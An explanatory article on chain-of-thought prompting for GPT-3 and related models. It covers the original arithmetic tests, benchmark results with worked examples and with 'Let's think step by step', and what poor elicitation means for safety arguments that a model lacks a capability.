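# Chain-of-thought prompting on GPT-3: reasoning gains found after release

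## GPT-3 at release and the tests it failed

Chain-of-thought prompting is a way to get better answers from a language model by wording the request so that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The best-known case concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020. Early tests showed that GPT-3 was weak at arithmetic with larger numbers and at problems that take several steps. In 2022, two groups of researchers reported that models in the GPT-3 family solved far more of these problems when prompted to write out the steps. OpenAI had trained some of those models further since the original release, so the prompt may not explain all of the improvement. The case matters for AI safety because a developer may argue that a model is safe because it failed a test of some dangerous skill, and a failed test can mislead.

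### How a language model produces an answer

GPT-3 handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On average, one token covers about 0.7 of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each possible next token. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

The model's parameters are the numbers that determine those probabilities. A training algorithm sets them by running the model over a huge body of text, comparing its predictions with the token that actually came next, and adjusting the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe training GPT-3 this way on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and English Wikipedia. The model has 175 billion parameters, ten times as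 many as any earlier model of comparable design. Nothing in the procedure singles out arithmetic, so whatever GPT-3 can do with sums is a by-product of predicting text.

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. When the user asks a question, the prompt typically ends with the question and then "A:", so that the natural continuation is an answer. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, only an instruction or the bare question. A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question, and the model continues the pattern. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, because GPT-3 can take in at most 2,048 tokens at a time. They also tried one-shot prompting, which uses a single example. When the examples show only questions and final answers, the method is called standard prompting.

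None of this changes the model's parameters, unlike fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of one particular task, often thousands of them. Brown and colleagues left the fine-tuning of GPT-3 to later work.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt yields the same answer every time. Sampling picks the next token at random, with more probable tokens coming up more often, so each run can give a different answer. For free-text answers, Brown and colleagues used beam search, which extends four candidate continuations in parallel and returns the one with the best overall score.

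### The release and the family of models

The paper came out in May 2020. On June 11 OpenAI (2020) announced an application programming interface (API), a service through which other people's software sends a prompt to OpenAI's computers and gets a continuation back. The company did not publish the model's parameters. Its reasons were money, the difficulty of running such large models, and the fear of misuse, since it can cut off an API customer but cannot take back a file that people have downloaded.

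The service began as a private beta, and for the first seventeen months only people OpenAI had admitted could try GPT-3 on a word problem. OpenAI admitted approved customers and, through a separate programme, a very limited number of academic researchers. That programme had tens of thousands of applicants by September 2020. OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries on November 18, 2021.

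GPT-3 refers to both a family of models and its largest member. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes on the same amount of text to isolate the effect of size. OpenAI later offered further-trained versions through its API, named alphabetically from ada to davinci. Their sizes are educated guesses. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) presumed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that they match four sizes of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

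| Model | Parameters | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | research model, 2020 |
| GPT-3 Medium | 350 million | research model, 2020 |
| GPT-3 Large | 760 million | research model, 2020 |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | research model, 2020 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7 billion | research model, 2020 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7 billion | research model, 2020 |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | research model, 2020 |
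| GPT-3 175B, or davinci | 175 billion | the original "GPT-3" |
| text-ada-001 | presumably 350 million | further-trained API model |
| text-babbage-001 | presumably 1.3 billion | further-trained API model |
| text-curie-001 | presumably 6.7 billion | further-trained API model |
| text-davinci-002 | presumably 175 billion | further-trained API model, source of the best-known 2022 results |
| code-davinci-002 | not stated | model from the Codex line, which OpenAI built for writing code |

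### Ten tests of arithmetic

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3's arithmetic with ten sets of 2,000 randomly generated problems in plain English, such as the sum of 48 and 76. An answer counted only if it was exactly right. With 50 solved examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter model scored as follows.

| Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
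| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Two operations on three one-digit numbers | 21.3% |

Accuracy drops quickly once the numbers pass three digits. Three-digit subtraction was more accurate than three-digit addition, a gap that Brown and colleagues do not explain. The last row, which covers problems like 6+(4*8), bears most directly on reasoning. The model got only 21.3% of these right, even though they use only single-digit numbers and it had added two-digit numbers without an error in 2,000 problems. The format may be partly responsible, because the model has to answer straight after the colon and cannot first write down that 4 times 8 is 32. Brown and colleagues took the more generous view that the result suggests some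 robustness beyond single operations.

GPT-3 seems to have computed its answers to arithmetic problems, though unreliably, rather than memorised them. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the three-digit problems in their tests and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model's wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a 1, which is an error of calculation rather than recall.

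Examples in the prompt also helped, though unevenly. On two-digit addition the model scored 76.9% with no example, 99.6% with one and 100% with fifty. On multiplication it scored 19.8%, 27.4% and 29.2%. One example was enough to show what sort of answer the prompt called for, and the other forty-nine added little. More examples of the same type evidently would not fix multiplication.

From the arithmetic tests as a whole, Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had "reasonable proficiency at moderately complex arithmetic". But it did little better than chance on tests that require comparing two sentences, such as deciding whether one follows from the other. The team had also noticed informally that it struggled with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. On the analogy questions that the SAT entrance exam used to include, GPT-3 scored 65.2%, while the average college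 applicant scored 57%.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggests that GPT-3's weak spots may come from processing text in one direction only, which could hurt on tasks that involve looking back, or "carefully considering a long passage and then generating a very short answer". The paper also says that scaling up pure text prediction will probably hit limits, and may be hitting them already. It proposes learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning and adding images as remedies, but does not include changing the form of the examples in the prompt.

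### Word problems: MultiArith and GSM8K

Bare sums don't test whether someone can work out from a story what to calculate, which is the part of school mathematics that most people find hard. Two collections of word problems matter for what came later. One is MultiArith, which Subhro Roy and Dan Roth released in 2015. Its problems are short and plain but take more than one step. A similar problem, not taken from the set, would be "A class of 24 children splits into teams of 4, and every team needs 3 balls. How many balls does the class need?" Dividing 24 by 4 gives 6 teams, and multiplying 6 by 3 gives 18 balls.

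GSM8K is longer and harder. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built it at OpenAI because they found the early collections too small and poorly suited to testing the limits of modern models. They hired people to write 8,500 problems and kept 1,000 of them for testing. The problems take two to eight steps, use only the four basic operations, and come with solutions in ordinary language. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The solution takes three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each. The researchers think a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem in the set. The set has fairly few errors. When contractors solved a sample of the problems again, they disagreed on 1.7% of them.

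Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 7,500 training problems, whose solutions spell out every step. They also gave it a calculator, a small program that filled in the result whenever the model wrote a calculation in a special notation. With one greedy answer per test problem, the 175-billion-parameter model solved about 33%.

In one of Cobbe and colleagues' sample problems, a kennel has three German Shepherds that eat 5 kilograms of food a day each and two bulldogs that eat 3 kilograms each, and the question is how much they eat in a week. The fine-tuned model multiplied 5 by 7 and 3 by 7, added the results and answered 56. The arithmetic was correct, but the model left out the number of dogs of each breed, which would have given 147. Cobbe and colleagues stress that such a model has no mechanism for correcting its own errors, so an early mistake usually makes the rest of the solution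 wrong.

To get round this, they trained a verifier, a second model that estimates the probability that a proposed solution is correct. They first fine-tuned a generator for only two passes through the training problems, because longer training made its solutions too similar. The generator then sampled 100 solutions to every training problem. They marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone and trained the verifier on the results. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the verifier chose among them. This raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score to about 55%. On the kennel problem, the verifier picked a solution that multiplied by the number of dogs.

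A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the verifier improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The method took more computation, because the system generated a hundred solutions to each problem and returned one. It also needed thousands of training problems, since the verifier did not help when the training set was small.

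### Flat scaling curves

A scaling curve plots a model's accuracy on a task against its size. The GPT-3 project relied on the observation that these curves tend to rise. Researchers call a curve flat when it hardly rises, and they worry that no model they could afford to build would be large enough to solve the task.

In the GPT-3 paper, ANLI was one of the tests where accuracy improved least with model size. Each item gives a model two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores about 33%. In the first round, with few-shot prompting, the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, scored 32.1%, and the largest, 1,400 times its size, scored 36.8%. The best system fine-tuned for the task scored 73.8%.

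Arithmetic accuracy, by contrast, jumped between the two largest models. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time and every other operation less than 10% of the time, while the 175-billion-parameter model reached the scores in the table above. Extrapolating from the seven smaller models would not have predicted this jump.

By the start of 2022, researchers had concluded that larger models did little better on problems that need several steps. Wei and colleagues, drawing on a 2021 study by Jack Rae and others of Gopher, another large model, write that standard prompting works poorly on tasks that require reasoning and often does not improve much as models grow.

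Accuracy after fine-tuning on GSM8K rose with model size, but slowly. Cobbe and colleagues assumed that each tenfold increase in parameters adds a constant number of percentage points, and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the test problems. Since accuracy was 33% at 175 billion parameters, the estimate implies a gain of roughly ten points per tenfold increase. They called the extrapolation naive and used it to argue for better methods, but it could as easily have served as evidence that grade-school mathematics would stay out of reach for a long time.

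About two years after Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated the model size needed to score 80% on GSM8K, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, several million times smaller than their estimate. Size had very little to do with this result. The comparison is far from like for like, because the model also had a verifier, wrote its solutions as Python code and learned from practice problems that GPT-3.5-turbo, a much stronger model, had generated.

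### The inability argument

An inability argument is the claim that a model is safe because tests show that it cannot do the harmful thing. Spelled out, it has four parts:

1. Causing a certain harm takes a certain skill.
2. The model scored badly on tests of that skill.
3. Therefore the model lacks the skill.
4. Therefore the model cannot cause that harm, whoever uses it.

The step from the second line to the third needs the most care, because it also assumes that the testers got the best performance the model can give. Trying to get that performance is called elicitation, and a test with poor elicitation measures the testers' method as well as the model.

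Brown and colleagues did not argue this way about reasoning, and OpenAI withheld the parameters partly because it worried about what people might do with them. The GPT-3 paper does contain a similar argument about misuse, though. The team asked professional threat analysts whether well-funded hacking groups, such as those that work for governments, would adopt language models. The analysts thought the technology might not be worth a large investment for such groups, because nobody had shown convincingly that it beat existing ways of producing text. Brown and colleagues still expected researchers to eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious users.

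By the end of 2021, one could nevertheless have made an inability argument about reasoning, roughly as follows. Any elaborate harmful project, such as a complex fraud, consists of many steps that depend on one another. GPT-3 gets two dependent steps of one-digit arithmetic right about a fifth of the time. Even with special training and a calculator, it fails two-thirds of a set of school problems, and larger models improve on this only slowly. So neither GPT-3 nor the next few models could carry out such a project.

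The 2020 arithmetic scores are the weaker half of that evidence because they come from essentially one prompt format, in which GPT-3 had to answer immediately after the question. Brown and colleagues had evidence in the same paper that the format matters. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76% zero-shot. It scored 86% when they recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises with a few solved examples, which made it clear that the answer was a single word.

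The 2021 result is much harder to dismiss, since Cobbe and colleagues had trained the model for the task and had it write its steps. But a model of the same size scored 55% rather than 33% when given a verifier and a hundred attempts per problem, and nobody had yet published a reason to think that 55% was the limit.

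## Prompting with worked examples that show their steps

In January 2022 Wei and colleagues, then at Google Brain, published a small change to the few-shot prompt. They added the intermediate steps, written in ordinary sentences, between the question and answer of each solved example and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) describes this as replacing pairs of input and output with triples of input, chain of thought and output. The method's full name is few-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

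### Tennis balls and apples

The paper opens with a single solved example. Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the question is how many he has now. In the standard prompt, the solved example includes only the answer, 11. In the chain-of-thought prompt, it also includes the steps before the answer: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11.

Both prompts then end with the same new question. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more, so how many does it have? After the standard example, LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters, answered 27. After the example with steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 apples remained after lunch and that 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. No way of adding or subtracting 23, 20 and 6 gives 27, so the model didn't simply skip a step in its first answer. 27 looks more like a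 guess of roughly plausible size.

After the standard example, the model is most likely to continue with a short sentence containing a number, so it has to produce that number almost at once. The longer example makes a sentence about the apples the most likely continuation, so by the time the model reaches the final answer, the 3 is already in the text and it only has to add 3 + 6. Wei and colleagues also tried prompts that kept only part of the worked steps, such as equations without words, and on the hardest problems these did no better than standard prompting.

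The tennis-ball example contains no apples and no subtraction. All it gives the model is a format for answering.

### The set-up

For the word problems, Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand about everyday objects such as trees, chocolates and golf balls. None takes more than two operations. In one of the hardest, a server room holds nine computers and technicians add five more on each of four days. The team put the same eight examples before every problem in four of the five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). For the fifth, AQuA, which consists of multiple-choice algebra questions, they used four different examples. According to the first version of the paper, they did not test different wordings of the eight to find the best-scoring one.

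The researchers did no fine-tuning and used greedy decoding, so each model gave one answer per question. They reached the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's public API, so by then any customer could have run the same experiment on them for the price of the tokens. Google's LaMDA and its newer PaLM, which had up to 540 billion parameters, were not open to the public.

The January version of the paper introduced the method and tested it mostly on LaMDA, with a small extra test on davinci. A later revision added the well-known full GPT-3 results, and another added code-davinci-002.

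### Results on word problems

The following table gives the percentage of problems that text-davinci-002 answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Problems | Kind of problem | Standard prompting | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | school word problems of two to eight steps | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| MAWPS | 2,065 | four older sets of word problems, including MultiArith | 72.7% | 87.1% |
| AQuA | 254 | algebra with five answer choices | 24.8% | 35.8% |
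| SVAMP | 1,000 | short problems, such as a price after a discount | 65.7% | 68.9% |
| ASDiv | 2,096 | short problems, such as who has how many balls | 70.3% | 71.3% |

Chain-of-thought prompting tripled GPT-3's accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy on ASDiv rose by one percentage point, about what chance could produce on a set of that size. On AQuA, GPT-3 answered 28 more of the 254 questions correctly than it had with standard prompting, which scored barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

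The MAWPS score is the plain average of four subsets, and its whole improvement came from one of them, MultiArith, where accuracy rose from 33.8% to 91.7%. The steps made little difference on the other three. Accuracy went from 90.9% to 88.8% on SingleOp, whose problems take a single operation, from 83.3% to 81.3% on AddSub, and from 82.7% to 86.6% on SingleEq. Wei and colleagues attribute these small changes to the problems being easy, since large models already did well on one-step and two-step problems and had little room to improve.

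The other large models improved on GSM8K too.

| Model | Standard prompting | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| code-davinci-002 | 19.7% | 63.1% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion parameters | 6.5% | 14.3% |

The first three models score within about four points of one another with standard prompting, but up to sixteen points apart when the examples show their steps. The standard test had therefore understated what all of them could do and hidden differences between them. The two OpenAI models got the same eight examples, and the one from the code-writing line did much better, which suggests that what a model had seen in training had a large effect on how much the prompt could help.

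The fine-tuned GPT-3 of Cobbe and colleagues had scored 33% on this benchmark, or 55% with a verifier. With eight examples and one attempt, text-davinci-002 beat the 33%, and code-davinci-002 and PaLM beat both scores. These were different models from the one Cobbe and colleagues used, so the comparison is loose and the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

The first version of the paper has a cleaner comparison, because it uses the same LaMDA model for both prompting and fine-tuning. With a calculator, the eight examples gave 19.5% on GSM8K. Fine-tuning gave 14.0% with 2,261 training problems of at most two operations, 20.5% with 4,080 problems of at most three, and 31.0% with the full training set of 7,473. So the eight examples did about as well as fine-tuning on roughly four thousand problems, but clearly worse than fine-tuning on the full set. The scoring may have slightly understated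 the prompted result, because only about 80% of the prompted answers contained the phrase "The answer is", and the team counted the rest as wrong.

### Small models did worse with steps

Adding steps to the examples lowered the arithmetic scores of the smaller GPT-3 models. On GSM8K, the score of the model that presumably has 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4%. The table shows the percentage of MultiArith problems that each model in the three families solved.

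| Family | Parameters | Standard prompting | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 175 billion | 33.8% | 91.7% |
| LaMDA | 420 million | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 8.7% | 32.4% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 7.6% | 44.9% |
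| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 7.3% | 73.7% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 42.2% | 94.7% |

Wei and colleagues found that the smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps, which made them less accurate than when they answered directly. This happened even on SingleOp, where each problem takes only one operation. The accuracy of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fell from 13.5% to 3.9% with chain-of-thought prompting.

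The first version of the paper put the size at which the method starts to help at around 100 billion parameters, but the full table doesn't support a single threshold. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM gained 66 points on MultiArith, more than the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did, and even the 8-billion-parameter PaLM gained 11. Size is a rough stand-in for whatever makes the steps help, and a model's training data and the length of its training probably matter too.

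The evidence for the GPT-3 family is even more limited. The experiments included no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, so the benefit could begin anywhere in that range. OpenAI may also have trained the largest model differently from the smaller ones, so part of the apparent effect of size may come from training.

Researchers often try an idea on a small, cheap model before paying for the large one. A pilot of chain-of-thought prompting on the smaller GPT-3 models would have shown scores going down.

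### Common sense, letters and coins

The method also works beyond arithmetic, since a model can write out steps for any question that people can reason about in words. Wei and colleagues wrote separate examples for each of five tests of everyday reasoning. CommonsenseQA (CSQA) has multiple-choice questions, such as where somebody who wants company might go. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need an unstated fact, such as whether a pear would sink in water. In Date Understanding, the model works out a date from hints. In Sports Understanding, it judges whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, and in SayCan, it plans a robot's actions in response to a request such as fetching a drink.

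| Test | text-davinci-002, standard | text-davinci-002, with steps | PaLM 540B, standard | PaLM 540B, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 79.5% | 73.5% | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| StrategyQA | 65.9% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| Date Understanding | 43.8% | 52.1% | 49.0% | 65.3% |
| Sports Understanding | 69.6% | 82.4% | 80.5% | 95.4% |
| SayCan | 81.7% | 87.5% | 80.8% | 91.7% |

The results for text-davinci-002 are mixed. The steps lowered its CSQA score by six points, made no difference on StrategyQA, and produced a gain of seven requests out of 120 on SayCan. PaLM improved on all five tests with the same examples. A tester with only the GPT-3 model could fairly have concluded that steps help with sums and dates but do little for general knowledge. The PaLM results show that this conclusion would have been too broad.

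One of LaMDA's wrong answers on StrategyQA shows how writing out steps can fail to help. The question was whether Harry Potter can book a flight on a real Korean airline. The model correctly wrote that he is a fictional character, which was the fact it needed, but then wrongly inferred that he can do anything and answered yes.

The team also invented tests of symbol handling that need no outside knowledge. In one, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". In another, a coin starts heads up, several people either flip it or don't, and the model says whether it is still heads up. The examples used two-word names and two people per coin. Adding worked steps raised the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA from 5.8% to 77.5% on the letters and from 49.0%, about chance, to 99.6% on the coins. PaLM reached 99.4% and 100%, though it had already scored 98.1%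 on the coins without steps.

These tests are close to copying, as the paper points out, because the examples contain the whole procedure and the model only has to apply it to new symbols. Harder tests use questions longer than any in the examples. On four-word names, PaLM and LaMDA both scored zero with standard prompting, but 63.0% and 13.5% when the examples showed steps. On coin questions with four people, showing steps raised PaLM's accuracy from 54.8% to 90.2% and LaMDA's from 49.1% to 74.5%. Accuracy dropped as the questions got longer, but the models were applying the procedure to more steps than the examples showed.

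The final tables do not include GPT-3's results on the symbol tests. A footnote in the first version reports that, on the two-word names, davinci prompted with worked steps scored 28.4% and a further-trained text-davinci model scored 55.8%. LaMDA scored nearly 78%.

### Reading the steps

A correct answer can come from faulty reasoning, so Wei and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen GSM8K solutions in which LaMDA had reached the correct answer. The reasoning was sound in all but one or two (the paper gives both counts). The paper prints one flawed solution, to a problem in which a third of 36 penguins jump into the sea, another third go into a cave, and the solver must find how many are left. LaMDA calculated 12 for each of these two groups, then answered 12 without subtracting anything. This was correct only because the remaining group also has 12 penguins.

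The readers were sometimes lenient. One problem asks how many pieces of pie the guests at a lunch took if they left 14 of 40. The model wrote that the guests ate 14 and left 26, which is the wrong way round, but its final answer of 26 was correct. The first version of the paper presented this solution as correct, and the final version labels its meaning as inverted. A stricter reader would have found more than one or two faulty solutions, though probably not enough to change the overall conclusion.

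They then read 50 solutions with wrong answers and sorted them by how much it would take to repair them.

| Fault | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip only | 8% | 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 (it is 600) |
| Wrong number in an equation | 16% | 15 hours a week times 30 dollars, where the model needed 15 times 50 weeks |
| One step missing | 22% | finding that the second of two recipes has 40 instructions, and not adding the first one's 20 |
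| Larger faults | 54% | 110 coins, 30 more gold than silver, read as 110 − 30 = 80 silver coins |

Nearly half of the wrong solutions needed only a small correction to be right. In almost all of the others, the model had misread the problem, and 8 of those 27 also contained statements that did not follow from one another. This model solved only about 14% of the problems, and stronger models may well fail in other ways, so the percentages shouldn't be carried over to text-davinci-002.

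To correct slips in arithmetic, the team ran a small Python program over each finished solution. It recalculated every equation and carried the corrected result into the next one, so that "20+10=25, 25+5=30" became "20+10=30, 30+5=35". LaMDA's score on GSM8K rose from 14.3% to 17.3% or 17.8% (the paper gives both figures). If 8% of all wrong solutions had needed only a calculator, the gain would have been nearly seven points, but the 8% comes from four solutions, so the mismatch isn't surprising. Even the larger gain would leave most of the failures in place.

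### Who wrote the examples

The method would be of little use to others if the gain depended on one author's lucky phrasing, so Wei and colleagues had two co-authors, B and C, write their own steps for the same questions the first author, A, had used. The table shows the accuracy of the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA with each author's steps.

| Test | Standard prompting | Author A | Author B | Author C |
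|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5% | 14.3% | 15.5% | 17.6% |
| Date Understanding | 21.5% | 26.8% | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| Sports Understanding | 59.5% | 85.8% | 75.4% | 81.1% |
| Last letters | 5.8% | 77.5% | 76.0% | 68.1% |
| Coin flip | 49.0% | 99.6% | 77.5% | 71.4% |

Every author's steps beat standard prompting on every test, so the gain was not an accident of wording, but its size varied by author. On the coin flips, the same model got nearly every question right with A's examples and more than a quarter of the same questions wrong with C's. The order of the examples also mattered. When the team shuffled C's coin examples, the scores had a standard deviation of 11.1 points, compared with 0.3 points for A's. All three authors worked on the paper and knew what the method was for, so examples written by outsiders might have varied more.

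On GSM8K, A's examples scored the lowest of the three, which fits the claim that nobody had tuned them. Examples with fewer words between the equations scored 11.1%. Three sets of examples drawn at random from GSM8K's training problems scored about 12.6%, slightly less than the handwritten ones. The advantage over standard prompting changed little with the number of examples.

Other researchers soon looked for better examples, and Huang and Chang list several attempts. One group found that examples with more reasoning steps raised accuracy. Another group's method, Auto-CoT, sorted a benchmark's questions into clusters and had the model write the steps for one question from each, so no person had to write them. That group also found that variety among the examples was important.

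### Newer models need the examples less

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether solved examples still improve mathematical reasoning in newer models, mainly the open Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 3 families. The tests used GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step, and some also included solved examples.

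For the stronger models, adding eight worked examples mostly gave accuracy equal to or below that of the instruction alone, whichever of several methods from the literature was used to choose them. The few gains were around 0.2 points, which is noise. Examples written by much stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, did better than the traditional ones and occasionally beat the instruction alone, but not reliably. Replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" left the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model about as accurate as before, which suggests that it made little use of the examples' content.

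Weaker and older models, including LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and the one-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2, improved markedly when given examples to follow, much as the large models had in 2022. Cheng and colleagues suspect that newer models learned step-by-step reasoning in training, whereas older ones needed the prompt to show it. That would fit the GPT-3 results, though the team did not test any GPT-3 model.

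They also found a flaw in common scoring software. The instruction asked for the final answer inside a box, a piece of mathematical typesetting, but the software took the last number in the text as the answer. It therefore marked correct solutions wrong if they ended differently. This mainly penalized prompts without examples, because examples lead a model to finish in the expected way. The uncorrected scores made solved examples look useful for reasoning when much of their benefit was in formatting. The 2022 experiments had compared one set of examples with another, so this flaw can't explain the jump on GSM8K.

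## Prompting with "Let's think step by step"

Cheng and colleagues put an instruction to reason step by step into all their prompts. That instruction became well known through *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, May 2022), which dropped the worked examples and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". With this method, called zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, text-davinci-002 solved 78.7% of the MultiArith problems, up from 17.7%, and 40.7% of the GSM8K problems, up from 10.4%.

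Until then, the gains had seemed to depend on the examples. Wei and colleagues had not reported how their models did without examples, so readers could not tell whether the eight examples taught the models something or only triggered an ability they already had. The five-word phrase contains no arithmetic or sample solution, so its success makes the second explanation much more plausible.

### Two calls to the model

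The method sends two prompts to the model for each question. The first is "Q:", the question, "A:" and the phrase. Because the phrase comes after "A:", it opens the answer rather than making a request. The model continues as if it had already written those words, and the natural continuation is a first step. Kojima and colleagues used greedy decoding and let the GPT-3 models write at most 128 tokens.

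The resulting passage may not end in a clear answer, so the second prompt extracts one. It contains the first prompt, the model's reasoning, and the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes with a number. For multiple-choice questions the closing words are "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". A short program then takes the first number from the model's reply, or the first capital letter if the question is multiple-choice. If the reply is "probably 375 and 376", the program takes 375.

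Few-shot prompts need only one call, because every example ends with "The answer is" and the model copies that ending.

In one MultiArith problem, Megan gets 11 pieces of candy from neighbours and 5 from her older sister at Halloween, and the question is how long the candy will last if she eats 8 pieces a day. The correct answer is 2 days, but text-davinci-002 answered 3, both when the prompt asked for the number straight away and when eight standard examples came before the question.

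With the phrase, the model's first reply restated the two amounts, gave the total as 16 pieces, and split them into 8 for the first day and 8 for the second. The second call repeated this text, followed by the closing words, and the model completed it with "2", the correct answer.

### Results on twelve sets of questions

Kojima and colleagues used the same phrase on twelve sets of questions, mostly ones that Wei and colleagues had also used. The new one is Tracking Shuffled Objects, in which three people swap balls or dance partners in pairs and the model must identify who ends up with what. The letter and coin tests were the harder versions, with four names in the letter test and four people in the coin test. The table gives the accuracy of text-davinci-002.

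| Test | Questions | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 600 | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| AQuA | 254 | 22.4% | 33.5% |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| SingleEq | 508 | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| AddSub | 395 | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 68.8% | 64.6% |
| StrategyQA | 2,290 | 12.7% | 54.8% |
| Date Understanding | 369 | 49.3% | 67.5% |
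| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 750 | 31.3% | 52.4% |
| Last letters, four names | 500 | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Coin flip, four people | 500 | 12.8% | 91.4% |

The big gains came on questions that take several steps. Scores on SingleEq and AddSub hardly changed, as Kojima and colleagues had expected, since most of those problems take a single operation. The score on CommonsenseQA fell by about four points.

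Two of the largest gains in the table are overstated. StrategyQA and the coin test have yes-or-no answers, so guessing should score about 50%, yet the model scored under 13% on both without the phrase. The prompt in those runs ended with "The answer (Yes or No) is". When the team shortened this to "The answer is", the scores rose to 54.3% and 53.8%. The original scores were probably so low because the program often couldn't find a yes or no in the model's replies.

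With the shorter ending in both conditions, the phrase lowered accuracy on StrategyQA from 54.3% to 52.3%. It raised accuracy on the coin test from 53.8% to 87.8%, a gain of 34 points instead of 79. The results on MultiArith (22.7% to 79.3%) and GSM8K (12.5% to 40.5%) were nearly the same as before. CommonsenseQA fell from 72.6% to 64.0%, a worse result than before.

The phrase also raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%, and taking a vote over many sampled solutions raised it further.

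| Outcome for PaLM 540B | Share of GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Right with and without the phrase | 7.7% |
| Right only with the phrase | 35.3% |
| Right only without the phrase | 4.8% |
| Wrong both times | 52.1% |

With the phrase, PaLM therefore failed more than a third of the problems it had solved without it. Some failures came from a glitch that made PaLM produce only line breaks, and others were reasoning errors. In one problem, a hiker has covered 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours and wants to average 4 miles an hour overall. When asked directly, PaLM gave the correct speed for the rest of the trail, 6 miles an hour. With the phrase, it divided the remaining 6 miles by 4 instead of working out that only one hour was left, and answered 4.

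Small models gained nothing from the phrase, just as they had gained nothing from worked examples. Kojima and colleagues tried five open models from other families, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and none scored above 4% on MultiArith with or without the phrase. Given the phrase, one of them, GPT-J, wrote "Step 1:" through "Step 25:" with nothing after the colons. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM improved only from 7.0% to 10.5% on GSM8K.

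### Compared with worked examples

The next table shows where the phrase stands among the other ways of prompting text-davinci-002. "Examples" means the ones that Wei and colleagues wrote.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| 2 examples, answers only | 33.7% | 15.6% |
| 8 examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| The phrase, no examples | 78.7% | 40.7% |
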